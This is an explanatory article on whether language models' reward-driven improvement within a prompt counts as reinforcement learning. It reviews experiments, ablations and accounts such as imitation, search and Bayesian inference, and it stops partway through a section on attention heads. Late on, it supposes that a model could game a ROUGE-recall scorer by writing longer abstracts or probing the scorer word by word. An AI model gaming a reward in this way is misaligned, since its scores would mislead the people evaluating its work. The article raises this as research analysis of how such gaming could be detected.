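# Whether language models' reward-driven improvement in context is genuine reinforcement learning

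## How can a model improve from reward without changing its weights?

Many language models score higher on a task, without further training, when the prompt contains their own past attempts and the rewards those attempts earned. This ability is usually called in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL), after reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Whether the name fits matters in practice, because a system that shifts toward whatever earns reward will probably also shift toward behaviour that earns reward by mistake, while a system that mostly copies its own earlier text may not.

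### Weights, prompts and examples

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the weights (the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts) and on the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers). Changing the prompt therefore changes the probabilities even when the weights are frozen, and ICRL depends entirely on this effect.

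In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a new case to complete after either an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), one worked example ("one-shot") or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). In one test, the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and rose faster in larger models. This is in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues meant the term to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

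### Ordinary reinforcement learning

The examples in few-shot prompting come from someone who already knows the right answers. Reinforcement learning starts without them. An agent finds itself in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a number called the reward, and lands in a new state. Its policy, written π(a | s; θ), gives the probability of each action in each state, where θ stands for the network's weights. One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the record of what the agent did and saw in it is a trajectory, τ. The return adds up the rewards along the way,

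R(τ) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The objective is to maximise the expected return, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], averaged over the trajectories that the policy would generate.

Conventional algorithms raise J by changing the weights θ. A policy-gradient method, for example, adjusts them after each batch of episodes so that actions followed by better-than-average returns become more probable and the others less so. The reward is a multiplier in the update, so reversing its sign reverses the update. The agent also has to explore by trying actions to find out what reward they bring, and to work out which of its many actions led to a reward that arrived at the end.

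### The loop

ICRL keeps the attempts and the rewards and drops the weight update. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, use the term direct ICRL for the simplest form, in which the prompt holds raw attempts and rewards with no summaries or written reflections. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, set out such a procedure as a short algorithm:

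1. A program sends the model a description of the task. The history of attempts is empty.
2. The model produces an attempt.
3. A scorer assigns a reward. The scorer may be a set of unit tests, a game environment, or a language model with a grading prompt.
4. The program adds the attempt and its reward to the history.
5. The program sends the task again, this time with the history in the prompt, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of episodes.

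One of Song and colleagues' tasks is the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. A sample prompt shows three attempts at 4, 9, 10 and 13. After each step of an attempt stands a score of 3, 1 or 0, according to whether a grading model thought that 24 was still certainly, probably or not at all within reach. The first attempt ends at 63 and earns 3 points in total. The second simply adds everything up, gets 36 and earns nothing. The third begins 9 + 10 = 19 and 19 − 13 = 6, which leaves a 4 and a 6 and earns 3 points for each step, and then throws the position away with 6 + 4 = 10. A reader who uses the rewards can see what to do next: keep the first two steps and multiply at the end. (The sample shows the format and is no evidence of learning. The worked examples in the task description happen to include a solution for these same four numbers.)

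Episodes can also have many steps. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, one task is to change the state of matter of water. In one recorded attempt, the model earns 3 points for going to the bathroom, 66 for focusing on the water in the toilet and 2 for turning on a stove, then runs out of steps with a total of 71. In the next attempt in the same prompt, it repeats the first two moves, tries to turn on the stove from the wrong room, and ends with 69.

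The surrounding instructions vary. Song and colleagues alternate between asking for a response unlike all the earlier ones and asking for one that will earn a higher reward. For programming tasks, Kwon and colleagues use a plainer prompt, telling the model that it is solving the same task again and listing earlier programs with the share of unit tests each passed.

In symbols, let *q* be the task description and let the history before episode *t* be

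Cₜ = (τ₁, r₁, τ₂, r₂, …, τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁),

where each rᵢ is now the total reward for attempt τᵢ, written out as text. The model's behaviour in episode *t* then follows the policy

π( · | q, Cₜ; θ).

The weights θ are the same in every episode, and the policy changes because Cₜ grows. Nothing in this expression makes a well-rewarded attempt more likely to recur, whereas a policy-gradient algorithm is designed to do so. "Reward: 6" adds a few tokens to the prompt, and only experiments can establish how these tokens affect the model's probabilities.

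### Three families of method

Researchers apply the name ICRL to three rather different kinds of system, and evidence about one does not automatically carry over to the others.

The term "in-context reinforcement learning" comes from work on networks trained for the purpose, usually small transformers (the architecture behind language models) in games, simulated robots or simple choice problems. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the training methods into two groups. Some teach the network to imitate recorded behaviour, as in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), where a transformer learns to predict the actions in another algorithm's whole learning history. Others train the network by reinforcement learning across many tasks, with its past interactions as part of the input. The trained network then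 improves on new tasks with its weights frozen. According to *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the only plausible explanation is that the network runs some reinforcement learning process internally as it handles its input. That inference is easier to accept for a network trained to improve across episodes than for a general-purpose language model.

In a different approach, a language model turns its experience into written advice. The best-known example is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). An actor model attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory and the score and writes a short note on what went wrong, which goes into the actor's prompt for the next trial. Reflexion keeps only the last one to three notes.

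In one of their examples, from a set of simulated household tasks called ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, walks to desk 2, and tries to switch on a lamp that is not there. In its note afterwards, the agent attributes the failure to the order of its search, which was not really the mistake, but it also records that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second trial it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. The agent got the lamp's location from the trajectory, since the reward indicated only that the first trial had failed.

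Both the score and the reflection seem to matter in Reflexion. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, the base model solved 60%. It also solved 60% when it could run its own tests but wrote no reflections, and 52% when it reflected without tests. With both, it solved 68%.

Direct ICRL uses an off-the-shelf language model without special training or written advice. This makes it the cleanest case for studying the effect of reward, because the only other thing in the prompt that could explain an improvement is the attempts themselves.

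### One task again and again, or a stream of new inputs

Direct ICRL experiments come in two easily confused designs. In one, Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues give the model the same puzzle, program or science task in every episode. Once a good answer is in the prompt, the model can score well by repeating it.

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the model a stream of different inputs from one task. In its Banking77 test, each input is a bank customer's query, which the model must assign to one of 77 categories. The model is told only whether its choice was right, never what the right category was. The state is only the current query, and past episodes serve as the training data would in a conventional algorithm. The researchers test the model on held-out queries every 500 steps. When the prompt kept only correct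 predictions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

A model cannot produce that result by copying old answers to old questions, so the gain has to involve some generalisation. But a query paired with a prediction marked correct is a labelled example, and ordinary in-context learning already handles those. A stream of inputs therefore makes verbatim replay an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that the model does anything more than few-shot learning from examples it found for itself.

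### Reading the curves

Papers on ICRL usually present their results as a curve that rises with the number of episodes. The meaning of the curve depends on whether it plots the current score or the best score so far. The current score is the result of the latest attempt alone. The best score so far is the highest that any attempt has reached, so it can never fall.

Suppose that each attempt at a puzzle succeeds with probability *p*, whatever came before. The current score then stays at *p* on average for ever. The chance that at least one of the first *n* attempts has succeeded is

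1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which for p = 5% comes to 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. The curve climbs steeply and then levels off, as a learning curve would, and the model has learned nothing.

The effect is large. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, solved 6% of their Game of 24 puzzles in a single pass. Repeated independent attempts, with the best one selected by checking the true answer, solved 49%. ICRL reached 90% with alternating instructions and 84% when the model chose whether to explore. The repeated-attempt figures all count the best attempt within the run, so they are comparable with one another, but 90% is not the success rate of the fiftieth attempt. The score on the current attempt rises and falls as the instructions alternate. If every puzzle had the same 6% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have solved about 95% of them, not 49%. Chance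 successes evidently cluster in the easier puzzles, and the history helped with puzzles that retrying rarely solved.

The benefit of plain retrying varies considerably by task. In Shinn and colleagues' ALFWorld experiments, an agent that reset and tried again without reflections also kept solving additional tasks until the sixth or seventh trial. On their question-answering benchmark, the same kind of retrying solved none of the questions that the agent had failed the first time.

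For this reason, a rising curve should be compared with a random-sampling baseline. This is the score from repeated attempts by the same model with no history in the prompt, plotted by the same measure. The gap between the two curves shows how much the history contributes. Monea and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy as the baseline, and the best-so-far effect does not arise in their design because the model answers each held-out query only once per test. Kwon and colleagues compared direct ICRL with random sampling on two programming benchmarks and ScienceWorld, and direct ICRL with true rewards did clearly better on all three. Because the baseline removes both the earlier attempts and their rewards, it cannot separate the effects of the two.

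That gap is why the name is disputed. Song and colleagues argue that the model behaves as a reinforcement learning algorithm should. Kwon and colleagues saw much the same improvement after falsifying or deleting the rewards, and they classify direct ICRL as a special case of in-context learning. The improvement could also come from search by the surrounding program or from the model inferring which task it faces.

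## What would count as reinforcement learning here?

Some of the disagreement between Song and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues comes from the term "reinforcement learning", which researchers use both for a kind of problem and for the methods that solve it. A system can face the problem without using any of the methods. Calling ICRL reinforcement learning might mean that the system faces a reinforcement learning problem (the problem claim), that its behaviour improves as a reinforcement learner's would (the behaviour claim), or that the model's internal computation carries out a reinforcement learning algorithm (the computation claim).

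### Problem, behaviour and computation

Textbooks define reinforcement learning by its goal of maximising a numerical reward and by its feedback, which evaluates an action without showing what the right action would have been. For example, a program that passes 30% of its unit tests gets a reward of 0.3, which shows roughly how good the program is but not how to improve it.

Direct ICRL meets this definition almost by construction, because the surrounding program gives the model scores but not the correct answers. The problem claim is therefore true, but it describes only the set-up, and a model that ignored every reward would face the same problem. Monea and colleagues rely on the problem claim to defend the name for their most effective methods, which keep only correct predictions in the prompt. They call the resemblance to few-shot learning cosmetic, since the model has to produce the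 correct predictions itself. The examples do come from a different source, but that doesn't establish what the model does with them.

Song and colleagues argue mainly for the behaviour claim, using what they call a "duck test" (if something looks, swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one). A reinforcement learner should raise its reward, balance exploring against exploiting what already works, do better as its history grows, do worse when it can see only the last few attempts, and do worse without rewards. They report all five. These results are not equally strong evidence, and the argument depends mostly on the drop in performance without rewards. An imitator would also do better with a longer history if the attempts in it were decent, and the prompt specified when to explore in the variant that scored highest on the Game of 24.

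Kwon and colleagues also test behaviour, but their test can produce evidence against reinforcement learning. If the model is a reinforcement learner, they argue, the reward for an attempt should control how likely the model is to repeat it. If the model is doing ordinary in-context learning, seeing an attempt should make it more likely to repeat that attempt whatever the reward. This is a good test, but it assumes that a reinforcement learner repeats its best attempt. A learner whose best program passes only 30% of its tests has good reason to write a different one.

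The computation claim needs an actual algorithm. Q-learning, a standard one, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it computes the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which measures how much better things turned out than the estimate implied, and then moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards the new information: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ. Nothing here requires a neural network's weights to change. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, in which learning consisted of adding beads to the boxes after good games and taking them out after bad ones. In a language model with frozen weights, the estimates would have to exist as temporary activity while the network processes the prompt.

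Song and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "emerges" during inference, which sounds like the computation claim. Kwon and colleagues conclude that direct ICRL is a special case of in-context learning, which is also a claim about mechanism. Both groups base these claims largely on the models' outputs.

### Can behaviour settle the computation?

Psychologists met this difficulty earlier with the two-step task, a game in which a first choice leads to one of two states and a second choice there may earn a reward. They use it to distinguish "model-free" learners, which repeat choices that were rewarded, from "model-based" ones, which plan with an internal map of the task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a range of strategies on such tasks and found that model-free ones can sometimes "masquerade as being model-based". They also point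 out that the task needs some randomness to distinguish the strategies at all.

*Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared transformers trained for ICRL with Thompson sampling, a method that draws a guess about the task from current beliefs and plays the best action under that guess. When reward probabilities are fixed, the order of past choices carries no information, so reordering the history must not change the probabilities Thompson sampling assigns to its next action. The trained networks consistently failed this kind of test, even when their performance closely tracked that of Thompson sampling. Matching an algorithm's reward curve therefore doesn't show that a network uses that algorithm, though a behavioural test like this one can rule it out.

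In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) looked inside a network that passes the duck test. They trained a three-layer transformer to find a hidden reward in a five-by-five grid from the record of an exploratory walk. In new grids, it came close to the best possible score after finding the reward once, and it beat Q-learning agents trained on the same record. When shown a roundabout path, it took a shortcut in over 60% of runs, compared with 2% for a chance policy. But Fang and Rajan could not interpret its computation as either standard model-free or standard model-based learning. The network stores intermediate results in its representations of earlier tokens and retrieves them when it has to act.

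Whether that is "a reinforcement learning algorithm" depends on how broadly the term is defined. One common usage counts any method well suited to reinforcement learning problems. Fang and Rajan's network qualifies under that usage, but so would anything else that behaved well enough, so the claim about computation would add almost nothing to the claim about behaviour. The computation claim is worth arguing about separately only if it has a narrower meaning, namely that the model turns rewards into some internal estimate of how good its actions are and that this estimate drives its choices.

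There is some evidence of this in a general-purpose language model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 70B play a two-step task in 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. They fitted simple models to its choices and measured the misfit, so lower scores are better. Q-learning scored 2,729, a version that considers only immediate reward scored 2,864, and a model that just repeats frequent past actions scored 5,745, which is worse than chance. Rewards and transitions were deterministic in this version of the task, so by Akam and colleagues' reasoning the fit alone is only weak evidence.

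The stronger evidence comes from an intervention. Demircan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features, and found a feature whose activity correlated with the temporal-difference error (r = 0.58). When they switched it off, Llama did worse at the task and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not make the choices less like Q-learning. This is the right sort of test for the computation claim, and the result supports the claim, at least for a game with two choices per episode, which is far simpler than writing a page of code. But the researchers found similar features when Llama predicted the next step of a random walk with no rewards, so the feature may be part of a general mechanism for registering surprise.

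### Four accounts of the improvement

Edward Thorndike, an early psychologist of learning, proposed two laws that anticipate part of this dispute. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* describes his famous law of effect, that actions with rewarding outcomes become more likely to recur, and his neglected law of exercise, that people tend to repeat previous actions regardless of reward.

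According to the reward-learning account, the model follows the law of effect within a prompt, using rewards to select which actions to repeat, avoid or explore. Apart from the work on Llama's internals, the best evidence for this account is that the improvement sometimes depends on correct rewards. In Monea and colleagues' classification tests, the gain over zero-shot accuracy became negligible when they removed or inverted the rewards.

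On the imitation account, which is closer to the law of exercise, the model copies attempts in its prompt, so its improvement depends on which attempts are there. The prompt may contain every attempt (unfiltered imitation) or only those with high rewards, the program having discarded the rest (filtered imitation). Language models do have mechanisms for copying. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that few-shot learning degrades substantially when induction heads, the parts of a transformer that copy tokens from earlier in the text, are disabled.

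Models can copy an action from the prompt even when the prompt reports that it failed. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, were to write a particular faulty command before and after the prompt recorded its failure. The command's probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement to separate the effect of seeing the command from that of the failure report. Seeing the command accounted for 83% of the harmful effect. These models are far smaller than those in most ICRL experiments, and copying was the part of the effect that improved with size, so the numbers probably overstate the problem for large models.

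The unfiltered version of the imitation account also needs a reason why scores rise, since copying a typical attempt should earn a typical score. The model may be reusing useful pieces of earlier attempts, such as valid commands, even if those attempts failed.

On the search account, the improvement comes from the surrounding program, which scores and selects candidates that the model generates. Evolution can similarly improve a population even if no individual learns anything in its lifetime. The account is most convincing where the program selects and the model sees no history, as in the repeated independent attempts at the Game of 24. Song and colleagues kept selection out of their procedure for this reason. They describe an earlier method of prompt optimisation, in which a program keeps the top-scoring candidates, as closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning. By that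 standard, Monea and colleagues' filtered prompts would also be closer to supervised learning, so the researchers who defend the name "reinforcement learning" disagree about where it stops applying.

The Bayesian account treats the prompt as evidence about which task the model faces. If *z* stands for the unknown task and *D* for the history, Chen and colleagues' definition comes to

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | z) p(z | D) dz,

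where p(z | D) is the updated belief about the task and K(a | z) is what the model would do if it knew the task. This explains rather well how a few attempts could produce a large improvement: the model learned the skill in training and needs only enough evidence to pick it out. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* cites experiments in which language models, given enough examples, updated their predictions much as Bayes' rule requires. The definition is also very accommodating. If K picks the best action for each task, the result is Thompson sampling, which solves reinforcement learning problems. If K reproduces whatever some other agent would do in that task, the result is a sophisticated form of imitation.

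### Two buttons

A small example brings out the differences. Suppose that a prompt lists four presses of two buttons, with these rewards:

A = 0, A = 0, B = 1, A = 0.

The question is which button comes next. The second version of the prompt flips the rewards, so each 0 becomes a 1 and the 1 becomes a 0, and the third leaves the rewards out. Suppose for now that any part of the surrounding program that uses rewards gets the same altered ones.

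| Account | True rewards | Flipped rewards | No rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learner | B | A | No preference, or B to explore |
| Unfiltered imitator | A | A | A |
| Filtered imitator | B | A | A, with nothing to filter by |
| Search (program returns the top scorer) | B | A | The model's default choice |
| Bayesian (no initial preference) | B | A | Depends on whose choices the record seems to show |

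The unfiltered imitator favours A both before and after the rewards flip. Button A is the most frequent choice and the latest one, and it also comes next if the model continues the sequence as a repeating A, A, B pattern. The other four explanations all predict a switch from B to A, so a switch would rule out pure copying but would not distinguish among them.

The predictions for filtering and search depend on where the flip happens. If the program filters by the true rewards and flips only the numbers that the model sees, the filtered imitator gets a prompt with a single press of B and still favours B. A search program that selects by the true scores also still returns B. Under a different selection rule, such as taking the model's latest answer, the search account predicts only the model's default. The slightly different history A = 1, A = 1, B = 2, A = 1 separates the filtered imitator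 from the reward learner. A filter that keeps every positive reward keeps all four presses, so the imitator favours A, while the reward learner still favours B.

A real model may do several of these things at once. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits language models' choices with a formula that contains both a preference for valuable actions and a tendency to repeat (or avoid) the previous one, along with a small rate of random lapses. Leaving out the lapses, the log-odds of choosing B over A in the button example are

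β(Q_B − Q_A) − b,

where β is the influence of the estimated values and b is the pull towards repeating the last press, A. If the estimates are simply average rewards, this gives β − b with true rewards, −β − b with flipped ones and −b with none. When b is larger than β, the model favours A in all three cases and looks like an imitator, yet flipping the rewards still shifts its log-odds by 2β. An experiment that records only the favoured button would miss this, and one that records only the shift could mistake a minor influence for the main one.

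### What other interventions would show

The same reasoning extends to longer attempts, where researchers can alter more than the rewards. Some alterations, such as reordering the attempts, are less decisive than they look. Order makes no difference to a learner that averages all its rewards, but Q-learning with a fixed learning rate gives recent rewards more weight. If order affects a model's behavior, that is evidence against exact Bayesian updating about an unchanging task, but both reward learning and imitation remain possible.

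Option names matter because they let a model choose sensibly before it has learned anything from reward. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), a set of experiments on repeated choice among options, names that implied an order or sounded pleasant drew models towards particular options, and performance could be very poor when the names were misleading. If a model still improves when the names are meaningless, it must be getting the information from its history, but it could be either learning from the rewards or copying well-chosen examples.

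The table shows what we would expect under each account alone. The reward-learning and Bayesian columns are the hardest to tell apart, and only reordering separates them at all clearly.

| Intervention | Reward learning | Imitation | Search | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the rewards | Gain reverses | No change if unfiltered; reverses if the filter uses flipped rewards | Reverses only if selection uses flipped rewards | Gain reverses, unless prior knowledge outweighs the rewards |
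| Remove failures | Some loss: less to learn what to avoid | Gain: fewer bad attempts to copy | No change if the program already keeps only the best | Some loss of evidence |
| Reorder attempts | Little change, or more weight on recent rewards | Possible shift towards the latest attempts | No change if selection uses scores alone | No change if the task is fixed |
| Scramble steps within an attempt | Loss where order shows which action paid off | Little change if the model copies single steps; loss if it copies sequences | No change if the model sees no history | Loss only if the order identifies the task |
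| Remove the selection program | Still improves | Filtered version loses its advantage | Gain disappears | Still improves |
| Give options meaningless names | Slower start, still improves | Copying continues | Poorer candidates, selection still helps | Slower start, more reliance on the history |

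## What is the evidence that models pursue reward in context?

The most extensive evidence for the reward-learning account comes from Song and colleagues. They ran ICRL on arithmetic puzzles, simulated science experiments, creative writing and competition mathematics, then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. They also tested it on text the model could not have memorised and examined whether reward labels affect the model's internal activity.

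### What the model sees

Song and colleagues used a program that puts as many past attempts into the prompt as will fit and writes each score after the word "Reward". An attempt at the Game of 24 gets a score for each step, while a creative writing attempt gets a single score at the end.

The exploration instruction is to write a response "completely different" from every earlier attempt, and the exploitation instruction is to try one's best to "produce a response that can achieve higher rewards". Song and colleagues call the method ICRL Preset when the two instructions alternate and ICRL Autonomous when the model chooses between them.

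A sceptic might say that the exploitation instruction amounts to an order to copy the high scorers. Song and colleagues' own summary of it encourages this reading, since it mentions building on the previous responses with the highest reward. But the wording in the prompt asks only for higher rewards and leaves the method open. (The ScienceWorld prompt that Kwon and colleagues used is much more explicit. It asks the model to imitate higher-return behaviour and to avoid repeating low-return behaviour.)

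A more serious problem is that the prompt includes a request to increase the reward. A model that raises its score on request must still make some use of the scores, so this can count as learning from reward, but it is little evidence of what the model would do with rewards it had not been asked to increase.

### Results on four kinds of task

ICRL Preset solved 90% of the 100 Game of 24 puzzles at least once in 50 attempts, against 49% for repeated independent sampling (Best-of-N). Two methods that use written feedback did no better than Best-of-N. Reflexion solved 44%, and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and then revises its own answer, solved 47%. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers in ICRL using a different prompt, so the feedback was only the model's own assessment. A separate program checked the arithmetic to determine the reported solve rates.

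The 6% of puzzles that GPT-4.1 solved in a single pass understates its ability, because the standard prompt requires a short answer and forbids retries within it. When Song and colleagues asked for a long chain of reasoning with retries, the model solved 47% in a single pass. Some of the benefit of 50 attempts therefore comes from having more room to reason. Self-Refine and Reflexion also had that room, with prompts that could grow to the model's maximum length, but they solved only about half as many puzzles as ICRL.

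The results in ScienceWorld were closer. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, and the simulator itself awarded up to 100 points for each of 30 tasks. Averaged over tasks, the best score was 88 with ICRL Preset and 87 with ICRL Autonomous, against 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for Best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion. In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model had access to the rewards from the latest attempt before writing its feedback, so ICRL Preset's five-point lead over Self-Refine is a reasonable sign that raw attempts and scores are at least as useful as written criticism.

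These figures are all best-so-far scores. Song and colleagues also plot the score on the current attempt, and ICRL Preset did best in the Game of 24 on that measure too. In the creative-writing test, GPT-4.1 had to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending with a randomly chosen sentence, and it rated the coherence of its own attempts from 1 to 10 against a fixed passage. This test gives better evidence still, because the final comparison used ICRL's response from the 50th episode, whatever its rating, but the highest-rated of 50 responses for Best-of-N and Reflexion.

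AlpacaEval 2, a different automated judge, then compared the passages, correcting for length. ICRL's win rate was 93.8% against Best-of-N, 86.3% against Self-Refine, 78.4% against a single long chain of reasoning and 59.5% against Reflexion. Retrying cannot explain the result, because only Best-of-N got credit for a lucky attempt. Changing the judge also makes it less likely that ICRL had merely learned the quirks of its own scorer, although both judges are language models and may share some of them. The much smaller margin over Reflexion suggests that feeding results back into the prompt matters a great deal, and that using raw scores instead of written advice matters less.

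The choice of reward also mattered. Song and colleagues found that the model had difficulty learning directly from AlpacaEval-style comparisons, possibly because the comparison texts varied in quality, so they used a fixed reference passage for the reward.

The mathematics results are weaker. The problems came from two difficult American school competitions, HMMT and AIME, and a separate reward model scored the answers. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

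| Model | HMMT: single pass | HMMT: best rival | HMMT: ICRL | AIME: single pass | AIME: best rival | AIME: ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 9.1 | 23.3 | 33.3 | 22.5 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 66.6 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 17.6 | 23.3 | 35.0 |
| Phi-4 | 5.6 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

Song and colleagues write that their method, ICRL, wins "in almost all cases", but it has the sole top score in only four of these eight. It ties in three and loses to Self-Refine in one. Most of the scores are multiples of 3.33, which suggests 30 problems per competition, so ICRL's lead with Qwen3 32B on AIME is probably a single problem. However, its scalar rewards took about a thousandth of the computation that Self-Refine and Reflexion needed for their written feedback.

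This comparison includes only Self-Refine and Reflexion as baselines. It gives no figure for repeated sampling, so much of the improvement over a single pass could come from extra attempts. The researchers also repeated the creative-writing test with these four models. ICRL scores exactly 50.00 with all four, as it would if the figures were win rates against ICRL itself. If so, Self-Refine narrowly beat ICRL with Phi-4, at 51.98%.

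### Removing parts of the method

The comparisons with other methods show that ICRL works, but they change too many things at once to show why. To find out, Song and colleagues ran ablations, which are versions of the method with one part removed or altered. Two of the resulting curves show the drops that the team cites in its duck test. One curve is for a version without informative rewards, and the other is for a version with only recent attempts in the prompt.

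In the zero-reward version, the program keeps the attempts and the instructions but writes 0 for every score. If the model were only copying its past attempts, or benefiting from a list of things already tried, this change should not lower its performance. Performance does drop, which is evidence that unfiltered imitation is not the whole explanation.

A drop in performance when every score is set to zero isn't quite evidence that the model learns which attempts are better, because a zero is not neutral. In the Game of 24, a zero means that 24 can't be reached from that position. A model that sees only zeros has reason to abandon even its good steps, so it could do worse just by taking the scores at face value. Leaving the scores out or shuffling them would be a fairer test.

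The gap between the normal run and the zero-reward run could also exaggerate the direct influence of reward, because each attempt goes into the prompt for the next one and the two runs soon have different histories. If the zeros make the second attempt slightly worse, a model that imitates its earlier attempts will have a worse example to copy in the third. After 50 episodes, a small influence of reward could produce a large gap, mostly through copying. Measuring the direct influence of reward requires prompts with identical attempts and different scores.

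Performance drops in the short-context version, which keeps only the most recent attempts. This rules out the idea that the model just revises its latest answer, but it is less useful for separating reward learning from other uses of the history. Removing old attempts takes evidence away from a reinforcement learner, but also from a model that uses the history to avoid repeating itself. The Game of 24 allows at most 3,888 different three-step calculations from four numbers, and independent samples from a language model tend to repeat the same few. A model that can see its earlier failures can avoid them without knowing which ones were better.

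In the exploration-only version, the model is instructed to try something new in every episode but is never asked to seek a higher reward. If this version matched the full method, variety would be enough to explain the gain. Its best-so-far curve should be interpreted with some care, since wild attempts that fail can't lower it.

The version without any instruction tests whether the model improves only because the prompt asks it to. If the model still improved, that would show that attempts and scores alone are enough to change its behaviour. It would not show whether the model was learning from reward or imitating, however, because imitation requires no instruction either.

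### Rewards from the same model

In the Game of 24 and creative writing, GPT-4.1 supplies its own rewards and gets no new information from outside. Song and colleagues argue that it can still learn because judging an answer is often easier than producing one, though they expect self-assessment to have a lower ceiling than external feedback.

In the Game of 24, for example, it is easy to see that 4 and 6 can make 24, but finding the two steps that leave those numbers takes some foresight. The scorer does reasoning that was missing from the original answer, and the reward makes the result available to the next attempt.

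This explains how the gain is possible, but it also means that part of it comes from extra computation. The scoring model examines positions one at a time, much as a tree-search program would, while Best-of-N makes each new attempt without such help. The comparison with Self-Refine is more informative because Self-Refine also uses GPT-4.1 to criticise its own work. Its 47% suggests that self-assessment alone is not enough, and that either the step-by-step scores or the use of the whole history makes a difference.

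The objection doesn't apply to ScienceWorld, where the simulator supplies the rewards, or to the test that Song and colleagues designed to separate learning from search.

### Thirty unseen abstracts

This test used 30 scientific papers that appeared after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model was given each paper's title and had to write the abstract. After each attempt, it received a score for overlap with the real abstract, which it never saw. The idea is that sampling from what the model already knows should soon stop helping, so further progress would have to come from the scores.

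The best of 1,024 independent samples scored 0.44 on average. Self-Refine, which did not use the external score, levelled off at 0.45, and Reflexion reached 0.46. ICRL kept improving over 200 episodes and reached 0.59. It beat independent sampling with about a fifth as many attempts, and no program selected or recombined the abstracts for the model. On its face, this is the paper's best evidence that the improvement comes from something other than search.

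The score was ROUGE-recall, a standard measure of how much of a reference text reappears in a generated one. In its simplest form, which counts single words, it is

recall = Σ min(c_ref(w), c_gen(w)) / Σ c_ref(w),

where c_ref(w) and c_gen(w) are the numbers of times that word *w* occurs in the reference and in the generated text, and both sums run over the words of the reference. Suppose that the reference is "reward improves the model". The text "reward improves models" contains two of its four words, so its recall is 0.5. The text "the reward signal in the prompt improves the language model on many tasks" contains all four, so its recall is 1. The extra words cost nothing. A related measure, precision, divides the matches by the length of the generated text instead, and it would fall from 0.67 to 0.31.

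Adding words can never lower recall and usually raises it, so output length should be checked. Song and colleagues report no word limit, average length or precision score for the test, and they don't mention output length in their instructions for running the code. This is surprising because they chose a length-controlled judge for creative writing. The rise in recall from 0.44 to 0.59 could reflect better guesses about the papers, longer abstracts or both.

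If the model worked out from the scores that longer abstracts earn more, it would still be learning from reward, but this would be a simple exploit and wouldn't support the researchers' conclusion that the model had uncovered unseen content. The abstracts could also have become longer, or richer in likely terms, without any help from the scores. A model with many earlier attempts in its prompt can combine their technical terms into one text, which will match more of the reference than any single attempt. Independent samples can't do this, because each one starts from the title alone.

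Single numbers could carry enough information to close the gap between 0.44 and 0.59, which corresponds to 30 words in a 200-word abstract. A careful learner could add one word to its previous text and check whether the score rose by 0.005, which would show whether the word was in the reference. At one word per episode, 200 episodes would be plenty. GPT-4.1 mini may not do anything like this. Repeating the test with a fixed word limit, and with scores shuffled among the attempts in one version, would largely settle whether it does.

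### Do the model's internals respond to reward?

As a transformer processes a token, each of its many attention heads assigns weights to the earlier tokens. These weights determine how much information the head takes from each one. Song and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and the creative-writing task to test whether the weights depend on reward.

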